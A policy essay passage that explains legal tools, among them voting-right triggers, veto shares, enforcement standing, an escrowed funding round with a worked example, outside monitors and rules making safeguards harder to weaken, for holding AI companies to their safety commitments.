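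Money doesn't help much if the people who broke a promise still control the company. A charter can address this by shifting voting power when a defined event occurs. Delaware law lets share rights depend on outside facts, including a named person's decision, as long as the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the rights. The New York Stock Exchange has long expected preferred shareholders to gain the right to elect at least two directors if a company misses six quarterly dividends. In 2011 the US Treasury used a similar right to put directors on the boards of banks that had stopped paying dividends on shares it bought during the financial crisis. Such rights don't require the current directors' consent, which is the hardest obstacle to a voluntary reversal. But two directors are rarely a majority, and a neglected safety test is much harder to spot than a missed dividend.

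Another option is to give an outside body a share whose only real power is a veto. When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a company run by independent trustees, who could stop any one owner from taking control. In 2007 the trustees let the Thomson family's holding company take about 53% of the merged business because they thought the deal would strengthen Reuters. They may have been right, but a veto protects a commitment only while its holder wants to use it. The same is true of the vetoes OpenAI's nonprofit holds through its Class N stock.

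### Keeping a legal challenge possible

Musk's case showed how standing, deadlines and reliance can prevent a court from deciding whether a company broke a promise. A contract can weaken all three obstacles in advance.

The company can solve the problem of standing by signing a contract that gives a named group the right to enforce it. There is a precedent in conservation law. A landowner who promises never to build on a piece of land usually makes that promise to one charity or public body, and many US states let the document name a second one that can also sue. Lawsuits are expensive, so in 2013 American land trusts started their own insurer to help pay for them. A safety group would also need a legal fund that the company couldn't cut off.

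Parties can also agree to pause or extend the deadline for suing. Delaware normally allows three years to sue over a broken contract, but if a written contract involves at least $100,000, the parties can choose a period of up to 20 years. If OpenAI had signed such an agreement with its early donors, a judge could have spent less time on when Musk should have sued and more on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. But the extension binds only those who sign it, and it doesn't stop witnesses from forgetting or new investors from buying shares.

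A laboratory that drops a safety commitment could make it easier to restore by warning new investors that it may return. In a dispute over land, a claimant can record a notice of the lawsuit in the public register, and anyone who then buys the land takes it subject to the court's decision. A laboratory's share documents could similarly warn that, until 2030, a named body may restore a profit cap or a safety veto. Buyers could still lose money, but they would struggle to argue that they had relied on the removal being permanent. However, investors ignore most of the many warnings they read. OpenAI's early investors received an unusually blunt one, and OpenAI still came under pressure to remove the profit caps.

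A judge willing to undo a deal also needs to know how to do it. Since 2010 US law has required the largest banks to file plans for dismantling themselves in bankruptcy without a public rescue. In April 2016 regulators rejected five banks' plans, including those of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. When Wells Fargo's revised plan also failed that December, regulators restricted the bank's expansion until it fixed the problems. An AI company's plan could list which votes, share rights and contracts would change, and who would provide computing in the meantime. But officials may not follow a plan in an emergency. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 it instead arranged a sale to a rival, UBS, over a weekend.

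### Expiry dates and outside monitors

Some commitments are easier to reverse because they expire unless renewed, but the drafter has to decide what should expire. A US law that let investigators collect certain business records lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it, which limited the government's power. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed the same way in September 2004, which removed a safeguard. An AI company should therefore put the expiry date on any permission to drop a safeguard, so that the safeguard returns automatically. The people who benefit from the permission will still lobby to renew it, and renewal can become routine.

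These tools only work if someone notices a breach, so the company also needs outside monitors it can't easily remove. OpenAI once promised to continue enabling external research and government access. Zhu found that the next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluations, and that OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention the reduction. A contract with the monitors would be harder to weaken if it had a fixed term, required fees to be paid in advance, and allowed only a third party to dismiss them.

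US nuclear regulators station inspectors at every operating power plant, and federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Inspectors had been at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Access gives monitors a chance to find problems, but they also need to look in the right place and be willing to stop work.

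### A $10 billion funding round with an escrow

Suppose a laboratory sells new shares for $10 billion, which gives the investors 10% of the company. It receives $9 billion at closing, and a bank holds the other $1 billion in escrow for three years. The contract has three main terms:

- **Trigger:** The laboratory releases a model trained with more than a stated amount of computing before a named testing organisation has signed a certificate that the agreed tests are complete.
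- **Enforcer:** A named charity can act on a breach, using a legal fund that the laboratory pays for at closing.
- **Consequence:** The bank pays the $1 billion to an independent fund for safety research. A special share held by the charity also gains a veto over the laboratory's new models for one year.

The trigger depends on two dates, the release and the certificate, so nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is.

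| Day | Who acts | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory releases a model without a certificate | It uses the model only internally, which the trigger doesn't cover |
| 2 | The testing organisation tells the charity that it signed nothing | It stays quiet because it wants more work from the laboratory |
| 5 | The charity sends a notice, which freezes the escrow and stops the limitations clock | Its directors prefer to negotiate in private |
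| 15 | The laboratory must produce a certificate or explain why it didn't need one | It disputes how much computing the model used |
| 20 | The charity takes the case to an arbitrator named in the contract | The laboratory asks a court to halt the process |
| 50 | The arbitrator rules on whether a breach occurred | The arbitrator reads the trigger too narrowly |
| 55 | The bank pays the research fund, and the veto takes effect | The laboratory files for bankruptcy, which delays payment |

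Courts often refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it, and they might see a $1 billion payment to charity as a punishment. The contract would be more likely to hold up in court if it made the tests a condition that the laboratory must meet to earn the last $1 billion. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a similar condition, under which former partners of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald lost deferred payments if they joined a competitor. A judge might still treat a safety escrow differently.

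The escrow would deter some breaches but not all. If the charity has a 90% chance of acting and a 90% chance of winning, the expected cost of a breach is:

0.9 × 0.9 × $1 billion = $810 million

If an early release is worth $150 million a week, the laboratory loses money by skipping five weeks of tests but makes money by skipping six. The veto is a further deterrent, and the only one left after the bank has paid out. A laboratory could also wait until the three years end and then release whatever it likes, so the contract might extend the escrow while any model is in testing.

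Even if the laboratory never breaks its promise, it cannot use the $1 billion in escrow for three years. If it borrows the same amount at 10% while the escrow earns 4%, the difference costs it about $180 million, or 1.8% of the round.

### Objections from investors, rivals and drafters

Investors would want a discount for the risk of a breach, but it need not be large. The new investors own 10% of the laboratory, so they would bear $100 million of the lost escrow. If the veto reduced the company's $100 billion value by 5%, they would lose another $500 million. With a 10% chance of a breach, their expected loss is $60 million, which would justify a 0.6% discount on a $10 billion investment. If they ask for a much larger discount, they either expect the laboratory to break its promise or distrust the charity, and the laboratory should find out which before it signs.

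There might be good reason to distrust the charity, because a rival could fund it and encourage it to delay a competitor's model, much as Musk's own AI company joined his suit against OpenAI. The contract could bar the charity from taking competitors' money and require it to publish its donors. Limiting the arbitrator to the two dates and the model's size would also leave less room for abuse, but the laboratory could then escape responsibility for dangers that nobody anticipated.

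The trigger is the hardest part to write. Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI that automates AI research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, acknowledging that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind's threshold for similar research once gave doubling the rate of progress as an example, but a later version left out the number. An arbitrator would have great difficulty deciding whether either company's threshold had been met.

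If reaching a threshold has severe consequences, a company also has a reason not to admit that it has reached it. Williams and Freund report this as one of the arguments for Anthropic's 2026 revision. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but noted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold. Anthropic had still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, so the change may not have been an attempt to avoid scrutiny. But Anthropic was both rewriting the threshold and judging whether its model had crossed it, and a contract with an outside tester would prevent one company from doing both.

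Testing deadlines and signed certificates are easier to verify than a model's capabilities, but penalties tied to them can punish harmless lapses. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and explained that the delay had improved their quality. Taking $1 billion from a company for that would make no sense. Smaller fixed payments for minor lapses would help. But a certificate still proves only that someone ran the tests, and a dangerous model can pass them.

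### Making weakening harder than strengthening

Whoever can reverse a commitment may use that power for another purpose. The US government reviewed Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on national security grounds and received a special share with veto powers when the deal closed in June 2025. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, reportedly after officials threatened to use the share. Workers there may have welcomed the decision, but a government could just as easily use its power over an AI company to demand fewer safeguards.

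Safety commitments can be made easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. At Anthropic, the same people approve both kinds of change through the same procedure. A stricter rule would let the board strengthen the policy on its own but require the trust's consent and 90 days' public notice to weaken it. American water law has worked roughly this way since 1987. When regulators renew a factory's permit to discharge waste, they generally can't relax its limits unless an exception applies, such as new information or a technical mistake in the old permit.

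When a company changes its safety framework, its notice should list every change. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially changing their frameworks, but Zhu found no drop in the share of changes that companies left unidentified. A marked-up copy works better than a written summary. The one Anthropic published with version 3.1 of its framework showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left out two. Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy for version 3.0, its largest revision.

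Someone still has to decide which changes count as weakening. Anthropic's version 3.4 guarantees the full, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where the previous version promised them to all staff with regular clearance. It also requires the company to disclose when it removes material from the public version. If the rule treats every mixed change like this as a weakening, the company needs permission for sensible trade-offs. Otherwise, the company could avoid needing permission for a serious cut by pairing it with a trivial addition. A company could also escape the commitment by moving its next model to a new subsidiary that never signed it, so the contract would have to cover affiliates and successors.

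Companies are less willing to make commitments that are hard to withdraw. In 2023 Anthropic committed to evaluating its models every three months, but a year later it extended the interval to six because teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. A company that expected to need a trust's permission for such a correction might never have set a deadline. Companies could instead adopt each new commitment for a two-year trial and protect it against weakening only afterwards. Two years is a long time in AI, though, and the newest safeguards, written for the most capable models, would have the least protection.
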